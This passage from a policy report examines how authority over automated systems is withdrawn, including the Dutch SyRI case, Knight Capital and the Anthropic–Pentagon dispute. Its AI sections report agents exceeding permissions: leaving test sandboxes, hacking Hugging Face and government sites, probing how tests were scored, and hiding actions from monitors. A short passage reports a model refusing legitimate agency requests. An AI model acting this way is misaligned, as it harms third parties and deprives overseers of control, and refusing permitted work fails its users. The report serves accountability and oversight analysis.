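The Dutch government also ran SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which combined data from many official databases to predict who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It had been in use since 2014, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. Unlike Robodebt, it had an express legal basis, because parliament had amended a statute to authorise it.

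Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, challenged the statute itself (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, 2020). The Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020, holding that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Article 8 lets a government intrude on privacy only as far as a legitimate aim makes it necessary. Fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but the state would not disclose how the risk model worked, so the court could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate. The court called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (quoted in Bouter, 2020) and declared that it had no binding force.

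The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. This made their case much harder to settle quietly than *Masterton*, where the department could cancel one woman's debt and hope that she would drop the case. The government did not appeal. But the ruling did not ban risk scoring, and a legislature could authorise a similar system with better safeguards. Bouter, a critic of Dutch welfare data-sharing, called the victory a sham in practice.

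### A system that became unlawful overnight

Australia had another case soon after the royal commission. Job seekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments, and those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose their benefit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened after parliament softened that rule in April 2022.

Until then, the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third serious failure to cancel the payment. The new law replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might deserve to keep the money. But nobody changed the software. As soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the program cancelled the payment without prompting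 the official to consider whether that was appropriate.

The employment department's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Before the bill reached parliament, Services Australia, the agency that made the payments, had asked for details and described a meeting as "critically important". The department said the bill was not meant to change any existing process, and the agency raised no further concerns.

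Tests did not reveal the fault because they compared the software with the department's business rules, which were also out of date. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024, and its head paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman said the department "chose to pass the risk" to job seekers. He was unsure whether it should have paused the cancellations in September, but thought it should have acted well before July once it had the draft advice.

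The program had cancelled payments for 964 people before the employment department (DEWR) paused cancellations. Another 45 people lost their payments afterwards because the department had paused cancellations under one section of the act but overlooked another. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR says it will remove automation where the law requires and compensate people who suffered from unlawful cancellations.

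### How each system ended

| System | Time in use | What ended it | Repayment or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years from the first pilots | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | Refunds, two class settlements, two corruption findings |
| Dutch childcare fraud policy | 7 years | Press, MPs and a change of mind by the top administrative court | At least €30,000 per victim; the government resigned |
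| MiDAS fraud findings | 22 months | The agency, under pressure from lawsuits, press and auditors | Reversed findings; $20 million settlement |
| SyRI | About 6 years | A ruling against the statute | None |
| Australian benefit cancellations | 27 months after the law changed | The head of the department, on legal advice | Compensation promised |

The two systems that ended fastest were stopped by the agencies that ran them. An agency can switch off its own software without waiting for a hearing, whereas outsiders first have to find out how it works. But agencies have reasons to delay. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, and stopping Robodebt meant admitting that those savings did not exist.

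Individual appeals were the least effective route. They helped the people who brought them, but Human Services could lose one after another without changing anything. Requiring an agency to either appeal a ruling against it or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position would fix much of this. But Australian officials were already supposed to give due regard to tribunal decisions and ignored the ones they disliked, so the rulings would also have to be published, and someone outside the agency would have to enforce the requirement.

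Class actions produced most of the later compensation in Australia but did little to stop Robodebt, because claimants filed them on the day the government announced the change to the scheme. Journalists found victims early in Australia and the Netherlands but had no power to order anything, and Australian ministers responded to the coverage by attacking the critics. The Dutch parliament imposed the heaviest political penalty, but only after the worst of the policy had ended.

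### What a study of failures leaves out

These cases do not show how often governments propose or run systems without legal authority. There would never have been a royal commission into a proposal that a department's lawyers stopped in draft, or into a faulty program that took A$40 each from a few hundred people who paid without complaining.

Hindsight also makes early warnings look clearer than they were. In 2014 the lawyers advised only that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and government departments often receive cautious advice about schemes that turn out to be lawful. Robodebt differs because of the conduct that followed, above all the removal of averaging from the Cabinet paper and the false explanation to the Ombudsman.

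Estimating how often automated systems act without legal authority would require comparing a random sample of them with their statutes, whether or not anybody had complained. The Australian employment department has done something like this for a single system. It commissioned a legal review of the decisions and a separate technical review by the consultancy Deloitte, which reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the decisions the system was producing. The department also disclosed an older software error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty stage for too long. Its technicians had known about the error since April 2020.

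## Incident reports: air defence, trading software and AI agents

Robodebt ran for years after the first legal warning, but a missile battery or a trading program can do its damage in minutes. Investigators of these faster incidents therefore ask narrower questions: what the system had permission to do, when somebody noticed that it had exceeded that permission, who stopped it and who let it run again. The answers depend partly on who investigates. Government bodies examined the missile batteries and the trading firm, while most of the evidence about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose agents caused them.

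### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar detects. In automatic mode the computer can also fire. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries had permission to shoot down ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, missiles that home in on radars.

Patriot batteries appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked its radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which fits two aircraft out of eleven targets.

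In the Tornado case, a person did approve the launch, after which no one could call the interceptor back. The British inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, that the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly, and that the crew had about a minute to decide.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, investigated all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reported that the public summary concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The operators were badly prepared for that role. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track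 other aircraft had weakened. The briefing also said that air-defence controllers needed a better way to talk directly to aircraft.

The military responded by withdrawing one permission and keeping the batteries in service. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a commentator's account, it barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to use an unencrypted identification signal that worked more reliably.

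That restriction did little harm in a war where Iraq's jets never counterattacked. The Board warned that future wars would probably be harder, and a crew facing dozens of missiles at once might need the automatic mode again. The current Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised systems that defend a base from the senior review, so operational commanders would presumably decide whether to restore that mode.

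### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges. The program had permission to send them until it had filled the customer's order, and then it should have stopped.

Before 1 August 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened that day, an old function on the eighth server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight lost $460 million.

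Well before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw huge positions building up in one of the firm's accounts but left the program running while technicians looked for the fault. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction too.

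Knight's account for the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it ended the episode with positions worth about $6.65 billion. The limit could have prevented nearly all of this, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool that monitored the firm's risk was not connected to the system that sent orders, so staff could see the account exceed its limit but no program would block the next order.

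The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires the broker to provide that refusal. According to Mondaq, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The duty falls on the broker even if a customer's program generates the orders, because every order has to pass through the broker to reach the market.

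The law gave the buyer of the $180 shoes no such protection. Visa's similar requirement for agent platforms is only contractual, whereas a regulator enforces the market-access rule.

The regulator acts late, though. Knight was trading again within days, and the SEC's order came 14 months after the failure. It was the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost it, and had to engage an independent consultant. One lesson in the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms need controls to halt a system that starts behaving abnormally. Knight's employees had no written procedure for deciding when to halt a system.

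### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents had permission to attack practice targets inside isolated test systems and to install software through an internal service. They did not have permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they did both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

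OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some of its credentials and copied four private code repositories. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked with another group, Redwood Research, on the investigation. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack seems to have grown out of their efforts to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

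Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The company's own chronology is unusually detailed on this:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet | One internal team noticed some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
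| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down the software service | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the connection | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

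Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI stopped the tests nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

Staff found a compromised service, took it down and blocked the route the agents had used. They restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after taking the service down, and the agents found another route within about a day. The people in charge of incident response did not know that the agents had been using the service to exchange messages, so they treated the problem as a software flaw. The tests might have stayed off for longer if restarting them had depended on the agents' behaviour as well as on fixing the flaw.

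OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate doesn't cover whether the team would then have stopped the activity. On 27 June, an alert reached the staff on call, who investigated, correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and decided to let it continue.

METR could not check that decision because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's investigation process or planned repairs. The chronology therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. That account is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but an outsider might have asked who was on call and what authority they had to stop a test.

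The final shutdown took several attempts. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was off. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic.

### Government websites and Anthropic's tests

Other agents reached US government systems that summer. One gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. The access was not discovered until August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after the discovery.

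OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing several cases in which its agents had done more on federal websites than anyone had asked them to (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Department of Education, agents found keys that developers use to access government data. At the SEC, they collected public information and then posted it elsewhere on the internet. The SEC said no non-public information was involved, and the department said its website and databases showed no effects. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

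In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. The earliest of these tests dated from April.

Few outsiders could have discovered such incidents on their own. An organisation that spots an intruder sees an unfamiliar account or address, and only the company running the agents has the records that link it to a particular test. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face learned the cause of its breach within about a week because it and OpenAI happened to be investigating the same stolen credentials. An organisation with weaker security might never have noticed the breach.

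### The developers withdraw their own permission

A company that pauses the training of its own model is revoking a permission that it granted itself. OpenAI did this twice in three months:

| What OpenAI stopped | Its condition for resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | After two weeks, by 18 August |
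| Its largest planned training run | Evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved as intended | 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apart from the restart on 28 August, which OpenAI announced later. Neither measure stopped all research. Some projects resumed one at a time under stricter controls, and OpenAI gave priority to safety work. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

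The September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company announced the pause on 25 September, but its later count of 11 days means the pause began on the 20th.

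OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test the safeguards, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them, according to company statements in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit.

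Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the patches.

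No outside body appears to have had a vote on the restart. Inside OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety, but in August the company was still working out who could approve a restart after an incident. Its rule for urgent pauses is clearer. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alarm and the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop.

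The company has also replaced its mechanism for stopping research jobs. In November it described Control Room, a system that can halt any research job centrally, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the results of earlier checks. If Control Room fails, the most advanced models stop until it recovers, and OpenAI planned to extend this to its other research within days. Another AI model monitors each training run and can order a stop without waiting for a person.

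This is close to the live permission check that security researchers recommend, and much better than spending nine days searching for stray copies. It would have made little difference in June and early July, when nobody with the power to stop the tests thought they should do so.

Anthropic's pauses are less well documented. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments. By November it had also delayed one stage of training a new model to strengthen security, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of Axios reporting. Like OpenAI, Anthropic seems to have made these decisions entirely on its own.

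Both companies accepted delays that competitors could exploit, so these pauses are better evidence than a written policy would be that a developer can withdraw its own permission. They are weaker evidence about how permission is restored, because OpenAI wrote the condition for restarting, judged whether it had met it and had a commercial reason to decide that it had. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after training restarted. Five days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled. According to Exame, employees at both companies were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had committed to either.

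An outside inspector who must approve every restart needs access to secret research and enough staff to keep up with it, and might cause weeks of delay over a minor fault. Limiting the inspector's veto to restarts after a breach of somebody else's systems would avoid most of these problems. The veto would still apply where the developer has already misjudged its own safeguards.

### The Minab school strike

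On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said anonymously that some staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Their accounts, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), are the main public source on the investigation.

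The officials say the failure began with old data. The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

AI was used through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps military staff plan and coordinate attacks. The old entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the school was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists once took staff hours, but Maven cut much of the work to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

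None of this shows that an AI system decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Maven was therefore not acting as an autonomous weapon, and it is not clear that Directive 3000.09's senior review would have applied to it.

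The dispute is over how far people relied on it. The officials say that some Central Command personnel trusted the AI too much and expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software can meet its contract while its users believe it also performs a check that nobody assigned to it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some anomalies.

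People could also have made that check. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so the military could drop them without breaking a rule or asking for a waiver. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

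United Nations investigators reported on 17 September that they had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

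The Pentagon's own investigation began in March. The officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the department had not released the report by 21 September and said only that the incident remained under investigation. Cooper, who ordered the investigation, also commands the force that carried out the strike. He told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but it was unclear how much of the report the public would see.

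## Court and contract disputes over who may cut a system off

OpenAI could pause its own models without anyone's consent. Cutting a system off is harder when one party supplies it, another operates it, and both claim the right to set its limits. The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the AI model Claude, because a lawsuit put their emails and memos on the public record.

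### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon still granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

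That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the concerns about reliability, but only a change in the law would address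 the legal concern.

Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the two limits, and she treated the call as an offer to relax them. Both descriptions are fair, because a commander who needed an exception during an attack would have had to wait for the company's answer, but only for a use that the contract otherwise prohibited.

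### The ultimatum and the ban

Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

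Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

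In 2010, Congress created the power to designate supply-chain risks because it feared that adversaries would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Six months to remove Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

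The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes the *Washington Post* as reporting that Anthropic's Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing campaign in Iran. In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven targeting software.

This revocation therefore took about six months, even though the body that ordered it controlled the systems and wanted the product gone. The delay is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since a military that expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep using the software in a war. But removing a planning tool from a headquarters during a campaign is also dangerous, so the delay does not prove that the fear was invented.

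### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
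| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | Possible covert sabotage by an adversary | What the supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Latest step | Permanent injunction | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, 13 October |

Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. She wrote that if the Pentagon had genuine security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing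 Claude despite losing in California.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In a four-page risk memo, the Pentagon had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the "core misunderstanding" of the technology on which the memo was based.

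The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees mentioned none. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

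The government's best reply on retaliation was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the Pentagon recording a concern. The D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), instead gave the company's refusal as the impetus for the government's action. The difference matters because the government may drop a supplier that rejects its terms, but may not punish one for complaining about them.

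On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this statute. It also said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

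Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but do not let it cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. A week later, he left it out of his next declaration and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

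Undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It also cannot see what users ask. A monitoring tool in the military version scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it test before anyone uses it.

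Hegseth accused Anthropic of seizing a veto, but the company therefore had no technical means of exercising one. Its two red lines were promises in a contract, and it could not check whether the Pentagon kept them. In June Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab school strike, and added that such a use would not have crossed either red line.

A supplier can still shape a model's behavior before delivering it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had caused the problem deliberately. But a restriction meant for the public can obstruct a legitimate official user, as happened here, and the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions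 into Claude.

The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that refuses a common task, but they might well miss one that does poor work only in rare circumstances. Lin pointed out that many defence software suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update, and that the Pentagon had identified nothing technical that made Anthropic more likely to do so. This is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it does not reduce the risk.

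### Who should set the limits on military use?

One argument for leaving the decision to the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, while the public has no similar control over an AI company's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

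The wording of Anthropic's limits partly supports him. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could cover only munitions that pick their own targets, or also planning software that ranks targets for a commander. An officer would need to know which before relying on Claude, and Anthropic might interpret the phrase differently from the Pentagon.

Even so, the right to command the armed forces does not entitle a government to every company's product. The supplier knows how its model fails, just as an engine maker knows what load will break its engine. Anthropic said it would rather lose the contract than drop the two limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is reasonable as long as other suppliers exist. If every capable AI company refused the same use, a few executives would in effect be setting national defence policy.

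A third view is that Congress should decide, because a company can rewrite its usage policy and the Pentagon its directives, but neither can change a statute alone. The case is strongest for mass surveillance, where Anthropic said the law had fallen behind the technology. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on the White House's new policy for military AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* considers what Congress should do next.

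Congress has not shown much urgency. When Hegseth's letters about Anthropic arrived without the explanation the law requires, the committees did not ask for it. A badly drafted limit in a statute is also slow to fix. Still, legislators rather than contract negotiators should decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. A supplier's refusal deserves more weight when it concerns reliability, because reliability changes with each model.

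### What other suppliers accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to supply models for GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, which is reason for some caution about his verdict.

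The two kinds of contract differ in who can widen the permitted scope. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits on weapons come from the law of war, statutes and, if the clause covers the Pentagon's own policies, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier's model could therefore be used in a weapon that was off limits when the supplier signed. Under Anthropic's terms, the same change would have required the company's agreement.

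If a safety layer is software that checks requests and refuses some of them, it differs from either clause because it could enforce a limit that Anthropic's contract only stated. But if the supplier controlled that layer, the supplier would have the kind of power over a deployed system that the White House set out to eliminate three months later.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while Lin's first injunction was in force. The memorandum replaces the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security and orders the update to Directive 3000.09. It also addresses the danger described in Michael's memo, that a supplier could disable or alter a model the military is using. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI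 system that US personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause covers what a supplier is able to do, so a company with a remote off switch would breach the policy even if it had never used it. Anthropic's models on Pentagon systems already met this requirement because the company could not access them after delivery. It is much harder to make a model comply if it runs on its maker's own servers.

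"Without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes right after "materially modify", so the clause could be read strictly to mean that a supplier may modify a system with approval but may never hold the power to disable one, even with approval. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well, which is probably the intended meaning.

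The fact sheet leaves out the words "prevent use of", which most naturally describe blocking a whole system, such as by cancelling its login. An agency could also read them as ruling out contract terms that forbid a particular use, like Anthropic's. On that reading, a supplier could not keep even a limit it has no technical way to enforce.

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This penalty also covers work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may terminate for default, which means the company is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

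An agency may grant a waiver for up to one year where national security requires it. The agency's head must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or say whether the agency can renew the waiver. Waivers under Directive 3000.09 have no time limit. A year should usually be enough to replace a supplier, since it is twice as long as the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude.

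The memorandum does not entitle a supplier to a hearing before an agency decides that the supplier has shown such a pattern. The Constitution may still require one, as Lin held in Anthropic's case, and an agency that counted public criticism as misconduct would probably lose in court. But Lin left agencies free to choose their suppliers, and an agency uses that freedom when it writes the same clause into every new contract and drops companies that refuse it.

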